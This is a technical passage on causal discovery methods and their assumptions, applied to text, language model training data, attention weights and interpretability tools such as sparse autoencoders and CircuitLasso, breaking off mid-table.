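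Most discovery software doesn't allow loops. The number of acyclic graphs grows so fast with the number of variables that it is hard to search them one at a time. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, avoided this search by using a smooth function that is zero when a graph is acyclic and positive otherwise. Their method, NOTEARS, fits the arrow strengths to the data while pushing this function towards zero.

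Let W now be the matrix of arrow strengths among d variables, and let A be the same matrix with each entry squared, so that positive and negative strengths cannot cancel. The diagonal of Aᵏ adds up the weights of all routes of k arrows that return to their starting point. An acyclic graph has no such routes. NOTEARS uses

h(W) = trace(e^A) − d = trace(A) + trace(A²)/2! + trace(A³)/3! + …

DAGMA, by Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, uses a logarithm of a determinant:

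h(W) = −log det(sI − A) + d log s,

where s must be larger than the size of every eigenvalue of A. For the foxes and rabbits, with strengths of 0.5 and −0.5, NOTEARS gives 0.063 and DAGMA with s = 1 gives 0.065. If we remove either arrow, both functions fall to zero.

The two functions differ more on long cycles, because NOTEARS divides the weight of a cycle by the factorial of its length. For a cycle of ten arrows, each with strength 0.9, NOTEARS gives about 0.0000003 and DAGMA gives 0.13. Bello and colleagues list better detection of large cycles among DAGMA's advantages. They also prove that the gradient of DAGMA's function shrinks an arrow only if the arrow lies on a cycle, which is also true of the NOTEARS function.

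Software that enforces acyclicity returns an acyclic graph for any data, so its output is no evidence that the system is acyclic. Given data on bees and clover, which affect each other, it has to leave out one of the two true arrows and overstate the effect shown by the other.

Evidence about acyclicity would have to come from a comparison with models that allow loops. *Differentiable Structure Learning for Cyclic Linear Gaussian Models with Latent Confounders* (2026) presents a method that searches among models with both loops and hidden common causes. But for two Gaussian variables, a loop and a single arrow can fit equally well, so the comparison cannot always show whether a loop exists.

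Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, used an acyclicity penalty to fit graphs to a language model's features. They trained sparse autoencoders on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, averaged the activations over each prompt, and fitted a linear graph to the 64 most frequently active features. The graphs for three sets of reasoning questions had 226, 260 and 234 arrows. They report that all three graphs satisfy the acyclicity constraint to high precision, which follows from the penalty.

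They also found that removing the penalty lowered their score for causal influence by about 26%, and took this as a sign that acyclicity helps recover a plausible causal order. But they computed the score by setting features to zero in the fitted linear model, not in GPT-2. GPT-2's design is another reason not to read the arrows as effects. Within one run, layer-12 activations affect only later layers, so no layer-12 feature can affect another. The dependences among these features must come from the prompt, earlier layers and the way the autoencoder divides up the activations.

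### Sorting variables by variance

Early tests of NOTEARS and similar methods on simulated data gave impressive results. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that a much simpler method often did as well. It has two steps:

1. Sort the variables from lowest to highest variance.
2. Predict each variable from those before it, using a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. Draw an arrow for each coefficient that remains.

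This works because each variable in a typical simulation inherits variance from its causes and then adds its own noise. In the river example, the variances of rainfall, the river level and the cellar water are 1, 5 and 46, so sorting by variance gives the right causal order. In Reisach and colleagues' simulated linear data, on average more than 94% of directed paths led from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one.

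NOTEARS can use the same pattern because it minimises squared prediction error. With two variables, the total error is lower when the arrow points towards the variable with higher variance, whichever is the cause. Changing units can therefore reverse the arrow. If we record rainfall in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance rises from 1 to 100, and sorting by variance puts it after the river and the cellar.

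NOTEARS did far worse when Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to variance 1, and again in later tests by Yi and colleagues. In a real protein-signalling dataset, only 57% of paths led towards higher variance, close to the 50% expected by chance. Rescaling does not make a simulated benchmark reliable, because correlations between neighbouring variables in simulated chains tend to grow along the causal order, and this pattern remains after rescaling.

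There is some dispute about the explanation. *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) re-examines the role of variance order and, according to *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024), includes examples where the methods do badly even though variance increases along the causal order. It attributes their failure on rescaled data to the loss of equal noise variances, which the methods assume.

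Some simulations are harder to solve by simply sorting variables by variance. *Reinforcement Learning for Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2024) reports that in its densest graphs, almost no paths led towards higher variance, and sorting failed whether in increasing or decreasing order.

### Loops when a model generates text

A forward pass, one run of a transformer over a text, is acyclic by design because each layer takes input only from earlier layers, at the same position or earlier ones. Researchers therefore know the causal order without running a discovery algorithm. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) impose this order when they learn circuits.

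A language model generates text in many passes, adding one token to the text each time. The last layers influence which token the model produces, and that token is an input to the first layer at the next position. Late layers therefore affect early layers, but only at later steps. The graph remains acyclic if we give each component a separate copy for each position.

A loop can appear when a researcher averages over the generated tokens. Suppose an early component E tracks how often the word "very" has appeared recently, and a late component L pushes the model towards writing it. A high value of E lowers L, which prevents repetition, while a high value of L raises E at the next position. If these effects are −0.5 and 0.5, the averages of E and L over a long answer obey the same equations as the rabbits and foxes. With equal noise, the averages are uncorrelated, so PC would find no connection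 between E and L even though each affects the other. Token-by-token records would show both effects.

Researchers can remove the feedback by running the model on a fixed text instead of letting it write. Ablating a late component can then change the model's predictions but not the activations in its early layers at any position, because the predictions are never fed back as input. If the model writes freely after the ablation, those early activations can change too. Running on fixed text therefore measures the effect within a single pass, while free writing also includes effects that travel through the text.

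Fixing the text doesn't remove the correlations. If the model wrote the text, L at one position predicts E at the next because L helped determine the word between them. If a person wrote it, L may still predict E, because a good language model can predict that person's next word. In that case L has no effect on E, and the earlier text and the writer's intentions are common causes of both. A researcher who records only activations could see much the same correlation in both cases.

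### Model-written text in training data

Feedback also occurs on a longer time scale. People publish text that language models wrote, developers collect some of it, and later models learn from it. This process is acyclic as long as we keep track of dates, because one model affects the next collection of text, which affects the next model. A cycle appears if we treat "online text" and "language models" as two undated variables.

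A simple calculation shows how such a loop can amplify a habit. Let h be how often people use a certain phrase, w how often it appears in the training data, and m how often models use it. Suppose that models use the phrase k times as often as their training data, and that they wrote a share s of that data:

m = kw

w = (1 − s)h + sm

The solution is w = (1 − s)h / (1 − sk), where sk corresponds to ab. For example, if models wrote 30% of the data and use the phrase 1.5 times as often as it appears in the data, the phrase is 1.27 times as frequent in the data as in human writing, and 1.91 times as frequent in the models' output. Each new generation of models moves closer to these values. If sk were above 1, the phrase would keep spreading until something outside these equations stopped it. The loop becomes stronger if people also pick up the phrase from models.

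The same process can eliminate rare phrases. If a phrase occurs in one document in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 documents misses it 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase might never produce it, and then neither would later models trained only on that model's output. New human writing can bring the phrase back, so whether it survives depends on how much human text keeps entering the data.

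In causal studies of text, an earlier model is a hidden common cause of every document it wrote. Two phrases may occur together because that model tended to combine them, and a thousand of its documents may provide much less independent evidence than a thousand documents by different people. Researchers can reduce this problem by using text published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which contains little of this feedback, but they can't learn from it how people have written since.

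## Words and documents as causal variables

Even text that people wrote without a language model is a poor sample of the world it describes. In the river example, each record measures the rain, the river and the cellar. A document contains what someone chose to write about such things for certain readers, and it survives because someone chose to publish or keep it. These choices affect which words occur together, but a text collection rarely includes information about them.

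### How text violates the assumptions

Hidden common causes include an author's beliefs as well as topics like the one that connects "goal" with "referee". Someone who thinks a full moon disturbs sleep is more likely to mention both the moon and a bad night, so the two can occur together in blog posts even if the moon has no effect on sleep. Genre and audience can also be common causes. A doctor may write "myocardial infarction" and "administered" for colleagues but "heart attack" and "gave" for patients, so "administered" predicts "myocardial infarction". In each case, a graph with only the two expressions and no arrow between them violates the Markov condition.

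Selection can also violate the Markov condition. Suppose a region has 1,000 house fires, lightning starts 20 of them, and 10% of fires are serious whatever the cause. The local newspaper reports every lightning fire, because they are unusual, and every serious fire with another cause. It prints 20 reports of lightning fires, only 2 of them serious, and 98 reports of other fires, all serious. Someone who learned about fires only from this newspaper would conclude that lightning makes fires much less serious.

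Writers also copy from existing documents. If 200 newspapers print the same agency report that a heatwave caused a power cut, a researcher who counts articles has 200 records of one event. These records are not independent, so standard tests overstate the evidence. Copying can also violate acyclicity. If a newspaper takes a claim from an encyclopaedia and the encyclopaedia later takes the same claim from the newspaper, the causal graph contains a cycle unless the researcher treats each dated version as a separate variable.

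Grammar and paraphrase threaten faithfulness because they make some expressions almost exact functions of others. Suppose medical reports contain the abbreviation "MI" exactly when they contain "myocardial infarction", and reports of this diagnosis are more likely to mention aspirin. Given either term, the other provides no further information about "aspirin", so the PC algorithm deletes both edges to "aspirin" and leaves it unconnected, even though each term predicts it. With looser pairs, such as "neither" and "nor", some conditional dependence remains but may be too weak to detect. *Learning to Focus* (2025) nevertheless assumes faithfulness for a graph whose variables are the tokens of a prompt and a model's output.

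### What a network learns from such text

Next-token training rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training text. An ideal predictor trained on blog posts that link the full moon to bad nights would assign a higher probability to a bad night after a mention of the full moon, whether or not the moon has any effect. But people also write down causal claims and experimental results, so a model can learn correct causal statements too.

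How well a language model learns causal relations depends partly on how often people repeat them in its training text. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) studied OLMo and BLOOM, whose training data is public. In OLMo's data, "smoking causes lung cancer" occurs 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Both models tended to be more accurate about relations that appeared more often in their training data.

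Models might do better on frequent claims only because those claims are easier, so Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment. They invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each into documents up to 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions. When they added reversed or negated versions, the model became less confident in the original claims. This is good evidence that repetition itself affects a model's causal judgements, even though 13,652 sentences about smoking do not each record a separate observation of a smoker.

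Several tests from 2025 found errors that fit this picture:

- *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) used 1,000 medical scenarios with too little information to establish a causal relationship. Every model tested systematically inferred one anyway.
- In *CLEAR-3K* (2025), models were more likely to judge that one statement explained another if the two shared words or concepts. Larger models recognised more of the valid explanations but were also more easily misled by this overlap.
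- *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) reports that some models did significantly worse when a text mentioned the effect before the cause, especially if it only implied the causal relationship.
- *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models learn spurious associations between sentence structures and subject areas.

Newer models may do better, and wrong answers alone cannot show which feature of the training text produced them.

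Models do better when the prompt states the causal graph. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, described two independent causes of one effect, such as a grill's gas and igniter, to more than 20 models. They compared the answers with those of 48 students from an earlier study. When the effect is unknown, learning that one cause is present should not change the estimated probability of the other. Most models' estimates satisfied this independence, while the students' estimates tended to violate it. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt made violations more common.

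*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) found violations in eight models when they answered immediately. Step-by-step reasoning helped most of them but made some worse. In an earlier comparison, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro failed a related test. When an effect is present, learning that one of its two causes is present should make the other less probable, but their answers did not show this.

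These tasks test whether a model can apply the Markov condition to a graph it has been given. A model could do this perfectly and still have learned the wrong causes from text.

### Reading a causal graph from attention

Researchers have also looked for causal graphs inside the network. In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) proposed a way to obtain a graph over the tokens of a single text. They applied it to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words from the words on both sides.

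An attention head gives each pair of tokens a weight, which determines how much information the first takes from the second. These weights form a matrix A whose rows each sum to 1. Let V be the matrix of value vectors, which hold the information that each token can pass on. The head's output is then

Z = AV.

Rohekar and colleagues compare this with a linear structural causal model, X = GX + ΛU, where G contains the direct effects, U the outside inputs and Λ their scales. Solving for X gives

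X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU, where (I − G)⁻¹ = I + G + G² + …

The powers of G add up the effects along routes of every length, so (I − G)⁻¹ contains total effects. The method has four steps:

1. Treat the output Z as the variables X, the values V as the outside inputs U, and the attention matrix A as the scaled total effects (I − G)⁻¹Λ.
2. Assume that the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The covariance matrix of the outputs is then AAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged.
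3. Convert these covariances to correlations, and use partial correlations to test whether two tokens are independent given others.
4. Give the results to a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. It returns an ancestral graph over the tokens.

The method uses only the last attention layer and treats earlier layers as supplying context.

For example, suppose that after rounding, three tokens have these attention weights:

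| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| From token 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Tokens 1 and 3 have a covariance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.41. Holding token 2 fixed reduces the covariance to 0.25 − (0.5 × 0.25) / 0.5 = 0, so the method deletes the edge between tokens 1 and 3. It treats token 3's attention to token 1 as entirely an indirect effect through token 2.

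### The assumptions behind the method

Rohekar and colleagues assume the Markov condition and faithfulness. They also assume that a structural causal model generated each training sequence, possibly a different model for each, and that each token's output vector uniquely represents that token. They argue that the causal relations among the tokens then also hold among the vectors, and that a sound discovery algorithm therefore returns an equivalence class containing the true graph.

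This step is doubtful because a vector can identify its own token and still contain information about other tokens. Let X and Y be independent coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. If we represent X by itself and Y by Y + 0.4X, we can recover each toss exactly from its own representation, but the two representations have a correlation of 0.37. Dependence between output vectors therefore need not reflect dependence in the process that produced the text.

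The second step of the method is also weak. Rohekar and colleagues justify it with the central limit theorem, which explains why sums tend to be Gaussian but not why the values of different tokens should be uncorrelated. If each token attended only to itself in the last layer, AAᵀ would imply that all tokens are independent, even if earlier layers had mixed their information.

Attention weights also restrict the possible graphs, because softmax makes every weight positive. Every entry of AAᵀ is therefore positive, and no two tokens are exactly uncorrelated. The method must treat a small correlation as zero to find a pattern like the grill's, where gas and igniter are independent until we condition on the flame. And if each text has its own graph, we can't use other texts to check the Markov condition or faithfulness for that graph.

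The experiments tested a narrower claim than the theorem. Rohekar and colleagues used the graph to search a film review for a small set of words whose removal would change BERT's classification of the review as positive or negative. In reviews of 60 tokens, their sets contained 3.5 words on average, compared with 13.1 and 6.4 for two methods that used attention weights directly. For a film recommender, their sets were smaller than those of the simpler attention method in about 25% of sessions and larger in 10%.

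The graph may therefore help find the words that BERT responds to. But the search tries small sets first and stops at the first that works, which favours short explanations whatever the graph. There was also no known causal graph of the reviews to compare with the output.

### Later work on attention and prediction

In a follow-up, *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues adapted the method to GPT models, in which tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. This orders the tokens, which simplifies the search. The researchers took models trained on real games of Othello and chess and tested them on random sequences of legal moves. For each sequence, they scored how clearly the independence tests separated dependent from independent moves.

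The models were more likely to choose a legal next move when this score was high. Removing attention heads with low scores did less damage than removing those with high scores. The score differed significantly between legal and illegal moves for sequence lengths from 15 to 22 when the researchers computed it with all the independence tests, but at only one length when they used raw attention values alone.

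So the partial correlations contain information that raw attention lacks. This may be because attention is more sharply focused when the model's input is familiar, not because the graphs are correct. Othello's rules determine which earlier moves make a later one possible, so checking many graphs against those rules would give more direct evidence of whether they are correct.

*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) studied a different kind of transformer, which predicts one column of a data table from the others. Attention from the predicted column tended to be higher for variables with stronger direct effects, but it correlated negatively with total effects in every layer. It reflected the size of an effect but not its sign. BERT may behave differently, but attention evidently cannot be interpreted as total effects in all transformers.

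*C²DLM* (2025) points to another problem, attention sinks, tokens that receive unusually large attention weights. Suppose two tokens each give 0.9 of their attention to the first token and 0.1 to themselves. AAᵀ then gives them a correlation of 0.99. If the first token attends only to itself, holding that token fixed removes the correlation, but leaving it out of the graph makes it a hidden common cause.

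*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which very different attention patterns produced identical predictions, and concludes that raw attention weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) gives a more favourable theoretical result for synthetic sequences, showing that attention scores can represent the underlying graph if each parent affects its child in a different way.

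Other researchers use the network's predictions instead. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to predict simulated time series, then estimated how sensitive each prediction was to each past value. These sensitivities recovered the true graph well. Attention recovered it fairly accurately in one-layer transformers but revealed little about it in deeper ones. The theory assumes faithfulness. Accuracy fell as the researchers added hidden variables, which produced false edges.

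Math (2026), in *seq2cause*, uses a next-token model as an independence test, to check whether an event changes the probability of a later one, given everything that happened before. Math applied the test to vehicle fault logs with 29,100 types of event, and argues that any large next-token model can be used for causal discovery without further training.

That claim depends on assumptions that don't hold for text. Math assumes strong faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and that causes come before their effects in the sequence. A fault log records events roughly in the order they happen, but the sentence "The cellar flooded because the river had risen" mentions the effect first. Even with a perfect next-token model, the test would mostly find dependences between words, not between the events they describe.

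### Asking a model about pairs of variables

A simpler way to get a causal graph from a language model is to ask it which variables cause which. The researcher gives the model the variables' names, asks whether each variable causes each of the others, and draws an arrow for every "yes". The model answers from what it has learned from text, so the method needs no data about the variables.

Verma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, tried this on Asia, a standard test graph about lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows. When the researchers minimised randomness in the models' answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both found every true arrow, but only 24% of the arrows GPT-3.5 proposed and 42% of those GPT-4o proposed were correct. Asking GPT-4o about three variables at a time reduced its share of correct arrows to 30%.

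The model judges each pair separately, so its answers may not form an acyclic graph. GPT-3.5's results imply about 33 arrows, but eight variables form only 28 pairs, so at least five pairs must have had arrows in both directions.

Correct answers can produce a cycle too. Illness can cause unemployment, unemployment can cause poverty, and poverty can cause illness. All three claims are true of events at different times, but they form a cycle if the variables are not indexed by time. Deleting one arrow would make the graph acyclic but discard a true claim.

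Pairwise questions also don't distinguish direct from indirect causes. The correct answer to "Does rain cause water in the cellar?" is "yes", but rain is not a parent of the cellar water in a graph that includes the river. The question doesn't specify which other variables are in the graph. In a chain of eight variables, correctly answering "yes" for every direct or indirect cause would produce 28 arrows, of which only 7 belong in the graph.

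This may explain much of GPT-4o's apparent error. In the Asia network, 18 pairs of variables have a direct or indirect causal connection. If someone who knew the graph perfectly said "yes" to all 18, 44% of their arrows would be correct, close to GPT-4o's 42%. The percentages alone do not establish that GPT-4o's extra arrows were these indirect connections, but a low score is compatible with good causal knowledge.

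### Combining the answers with data

Recent hybrid methods use data to decide which edges exist and a language model mainly to decide their direction. This makes sense because independence tests often leave directions undetermined, while a language model asked about a pair of variables cannot easily distinguish a direct effect from an indirect one.

Tench and Demeester's method pools the output of several discovery algorithms. An expert (a person or a language model) may reject or orient edges that the algorithms disagree about, but never adds new ones. The method adds the most widely supported edges first and avoids any direction that would complete a cycle, so the resulting graph is always acyclic. However, an early mistake can prevent the method from adding a correctly directed edge later.

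Tench and Demeester assume that the expert will accept an indirect cause as grounds for an edge, so the expert will not block a wrong arrow from rain to the cellar if the algorithms propose one. They tested the method with a simulated expert that gave correct answers a fixed share of the time. On clean data, the method found significantly more of the true edges than a version of PC in all 26 settings they compared, but the share of its edges that were correct was significantly higher in only one. Using an expert who could recognise direct causes raised the share of correct edges but did not help the method find more of the true ones.

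Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, are more cautious about the language model's answers. They give the model only the names and descriptions of the variables, ask it five times which arrows are required and which are forbidden, and keep only those that appear in all five answers. A required arrow counts only if the data already support an edge between the two variables.

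The system searches for an acyclic graph that fits both the language model's answers and the independence tests. If no such graph exists, it discards the least credible claims until one does, so strong statistical evidence can override the language model's answers. In one example with 23 test results, it recovered the true graph by progressively discarding results, including a mistaken independence. The method still assumes acyclicity and no hidden common causes. Also, five identical answers from one model may all repeat the same error in its training text.

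Verma and colleagues allow for hidden common causes. They start with an ancestral graph from FCI and ask the language model about the edges where an answer would be most informative. The model's answers refine the graph, but an end of an edge can remain a circle if neither the data nor the answers determine its mark. This avoids forcing every answer into an ordinary acyclic graph.

These hybrids are hard to evaluate when the language model's training data may describe the test graph. Asia and similar graphs appear in many publications, so a model could reproduce the whole graph from memory. Li and Russo therefore also built random graphs from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from the web. These graphs are unlikely to appear in the training data, but the claim behind each individual arrow may still be there.

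## Activations as causal variables

Researchers have to infer the causal graph for words and documents, but they already know it for activations because the network's program specifies which numbers enter each computation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect* that "the compute graph is the causal graph", and specify that they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data.

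### The network as a structural causal model

In this model the prompt is the outside input, the activations and the output are the variables, and the network's own operations are the equations. In the language model that McGrath and colleagues study, the residual stream z at layer l and position t obeys

z(l, t) = z(l − 1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t).

Here a is the attention output, which depends on the previous layer's streams at position t and all earlier positions, and m is the MLP output, which depends only on the stream at position t.

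All variation in the activations comes from the prompts, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the causal model as the network together with a distribution of prompts. With a different distribution, the same weights can produce very different activation statistics. Suppose one attention head responds to French and another to legal terms. If the prompts are French contracts and English recipes, the two heads are perfectly correlated. They are uncorrelated if the prompts include equal numbers of French contracts, English contracts, French recipes and English recipes.

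For Pearl and Verma's theorem to apply, the whole prompt has to be a single input variable in the graph. The network then satisfies the Markov condition. If each token were a separate input, the inputs would be dependent, since "rain" makes "umbrella" more likely, and the theorem requires independent inputs.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and change every activation in a network with perfect precision. But a complete graph of the activations is too large to explain much. GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, has 24 layers, and its residual stream holds 1,024 numbers per token at each layer, so a 100-token prompt produces about 2.5 million numbers there alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the variables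 that explain a network's behaviour are generally not its neurons or weights, and that researchers have to posit and discover them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

In practice, researchers select some components, average over positions, or define new variables such as sparse autoencoder features. They then often infer the connections between these variables statistically, which again requires the usual assumptions. The choice of prompts also limits which variables they can find. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that provably recovers concepts that vary separately in its training data. If sentiment and topic always change together in that data, the autoencoder cannot separate them.

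### How determinism deletes a true edge

Suppose each prompt mentions France, Italy, Japan or China with equal probability. An early component Z encodes the country, and a later component A is on for the European countries and off for the Asian ones. A third component, C, responds to A and to other words in the prompt. It is on in 90% of prompts where A is on and in 10% of those where A is off. The true graph is Z → A → C.

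PC starts with all three edges, since every pair is dependent, and then goes wrong:

1. It tests A and C with Z held fixed. Among prompts about France, A is always on, so it cannot predict anything about C. The same is true for each of the other countries. A and C are independent given Z, and PC deletes the true edge between them.
2. It tests Z and C with A held fixed. Prompts about France and Italy both turn C on 90% of the time, so Z and C are independent given A. PC correctly deletes this edge.

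The resulting graph has an edge between Z and A but leaves C unconnected, even though the country predicts C with 90% accuracy. If Z also affected C directly, PC would keep the edge between Z and C but still delete the edge between A and C.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses the same three-variable pattern to explain why PC is unsound when some variables are functions of others. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) notes that deterministic variables often violate faithfulness in practice, although unfaithful models have measure zero. In a network, the violation occurs for any weights, because the activations have no noise of their own.

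An intervention solves the problem in this example. If a researcher turns A on in prompts about Japan, C comes on 90% of the time instead of 10%. Setting A at random gives it variation that Z does not determine, so its effect on C can be detected.

Exact measurement makes the problem worse for a purely observational study. Deep in the network, an activation at the end of the prompt usually has a slightly different value for every prompt, unless it is often exactly zero. With exact arithmetic, one such value would identify the prompt and so determine all the other activations. Any two such activations would be independent given a third, and the PC algorithm with a perfect independence test would delete almost every edge. Real tests avoid this by treating nearby values as similar, so their results depend on how much they smooth the data.

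A linear test can keep an edge that a perfect test would delete, but only because it does not detect some of the determinism. Suppose Z is symmetric around zero, A = Z², and C is A plus the influence of other words. Z is uncorrelated with both A and C, so holding Z fixed in a linear test does not weaken the correlation between A and C. The test therefore keeps the true edge A → C, but it also deletes the true edge Z → A because Z and A are uncorrelated.

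Treating a whole vector as one variable can help when some of its parts determine others. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives an example in which this determinism within a vector X makes the PC algorithm miss every edge between the parts of X and another variable Y, but PC finds the connection when it treats X as a single variable. This approach does not help with a chain of whole layers, because the residual streams at one layer determine those at the next.

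### A separation rule for determined variables

Ordinary d-separation can't predict these extra independences, because it uses only the arrows and ignores which variables are exact functions of their parents. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl extended d-separation to use this information. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013), which dates from 1988, calls the extension ID-separation, and later papers call it D-separation, with a capital D.

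Under the rule, a set S can still block a path in the same two ways, but it also blocks a path if it determines the value of either end, or of the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path. In the country example, Z determines A, which is one end of the path A → C, so Z blocks that path and the rule correctly implies that A and C are independent given Z.

The original papers state the rule more broadly. In *Causal Networks*, also from 1988, Verma and Pearl (2013) say that a path is blocked if S determines any variable on it. Taken literally, this would block a path at a collider in S, so conditioning on the grill's flame could never make gas and igniter dependent. A proof in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) avoids this problem by applying the condition only to the path's ends and non-colliders.

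*Bayes-Ball* (2013) gives a procedure for finding every variable that a set of variables S determines. The procedure starts with the members of S, adds every deterministic variable whose parents are all already included, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. If S contains the prompt, the procedure adds the first layer, then the second, and eventually the whole network. If S contains the layer-12 residual streams at every position, it adds everything after layer 12.

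Geiger and Pearl report that the rule finds every independence that follows from the graph and the list of deterministic variables. But it can miss independences that depend on the specific functions. *Factored space models* (2024) says there are simple counterexamples when some variables are functions of others. For example, a vector might contain two independent numbers, with one feature computed from the first and another from the second. The features are independent, but the path feature 1 ← vector → feature 2 is open under the rule. Sparse autoencoder features are also functions of a shared vector, so the same problem can arise with them.

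### What a partial graph leaves out

The prompt causes every activation, directly or indirectly. If a researcher leaves it out of the graph, it is a hidden common cause of all the activations, so they can be dependent without affecting one another. If the researcher includes it and conditions on it, every activation is constant and there is no dependence left to test. Either way, the data violate at least one of the usual assumptions.

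Leaving out components causes the same trouble on a smaller scale, because the residual stream carries each component's output to all later layers. Suppose a head U in layer 2 affects a component A in layer 5 and a component C in layer 9:

A = U + E

C = U + F

where E and F are the effects of other parts of the prompt, and U, E and F are independent with variance 1. A has no effect on C, but their correlation is 0.5, and a regression of C on A gives a coefficient of 0.5. If the researcher did not record U, the network's known order makes the mistake look more convincing, because it rules out an arrow from C to A and seems to leave only A → C. Ablating A would not change C at all.

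Each activation is the sum of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and an error, and later layers receive both. The error would do little harm if it were independent noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it is, using about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained linear regressions to predict the error from the activation and evaluated them on held-out activations.

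The regressions explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the autoencoder. The squared length of the error was more predictable, with 80% to 95% of its variance explained at most depths. The error therefore shares a lot of structure with the activation, so it can be correlated with the recorded features.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error also affects the model's output. When Engels and colleagues replaced activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's predictions became worse, and the linearly predictable and unpredictable parts of the error contributed roughly in proportion to their size. The tokens that larger autoencoders reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller autoencoders did. In middle layers, the amount of unpredictable error stayed about the same as the autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active features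 per token stayed fixed. Training a bigger autoencoder may therefore not remove this hidden cause.

Suppose the layer-5 autoencoder has a feature for the word "contract" but none for legal language in general. The information about legal language stays in the reconstruction error, and the residual stream carries it to layers 6 and 7. If one feature in each of those layers responds to it, those features will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Including the error as a variable would remove this hidden cause, but the features and the error together make up the whole activation. If the researcher recorded both at every position, they would determine everything in later layers, and the problem of determinism would return.

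### CircuitLasso

Yin and colleagues developed CircuitLasso to find circuits without intervening on each possible connection, which takes too long for tens of thousands of autoencoder features. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts, record the activation of each component, and average it over the tokens of each prompt.
2. List the components in the order in which the network computes them.
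3. Predict each component from all the earlier ones, using a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. This penalty, known as the lasso, sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
4. Use the remaining coefficients to draw the arrows.

If X contains the recorded activations and A the coefficients, the method minimises

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in A),

where a larger λ gives fewer arrows. The network's order guarantees that the graph is acyclic, so the method needs no acyclicity penalty and cannot gain an advantage by sorting variables by variance.

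An appendix sets out how far the method meets the usual assumptions:

- **Causal sufficiency** holds only approximately, because of the residual stream and autoencoder error.
- **The noise** is not random, since the same prompt always gives the same activations. It represents the difference between the network's real computation and the best linear approximation to it.
- **Linearity** is false, because attention, normalisation and the MLPs are all nonlinear.
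- **Acyclicity** comes from the network's design.

Yin and colleagues therefore don't rely on theorems that guarantee recovery of the true graph. They describe the result as a sparse summary of linear dependences and warn against treating its coefficients as exact causal effects.

Their defence of the arrows is still too generous. They argue that a real dependence will generically have a nonzero linear coefficient. This resembles the measure-zero argument for faithfulness and has similar exceptions. If a component computes the exclusive-or of two earlier ones that behave like independent coin tosses, both coefficients are zero. They also call the graph conservative because the penalty removes weak dependences, whether from omitted causes or small real effects. But an omitted cause can also produce a strong dependence, such as the coefficient of 0.5 between A and C, which a penalty on size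 will not reliably remove.

Determinism can also prevent regression from separating the effects of two variables. Suppose one head's output is always half of another's (H₂ = 0.5H₁), and a later component equals H₁ + H₂. In the recorded data, this component also equals 1.5H₁, or 3H₂. CircuitLasso rescales predictors to the same size before fitting, which makes the two heads' outputs identical. The regression can then divide the effect between them in many ways that fit equally well and have the same penalty. Changing one head's output without changing the other's would distinguish their effects.

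Yin and colleagues tested the method on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They compared it with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and with a more accurate version that uses integrated gradients, which are averaged along a path between two inputs. The table gives averages over 16 synthetic tasks. Precision is the share of reported connections that are correct, and recall is the share of true connections found.

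| Method | Spurious edges | Missed edges | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.85 | 2.23 | 51% | 30% |
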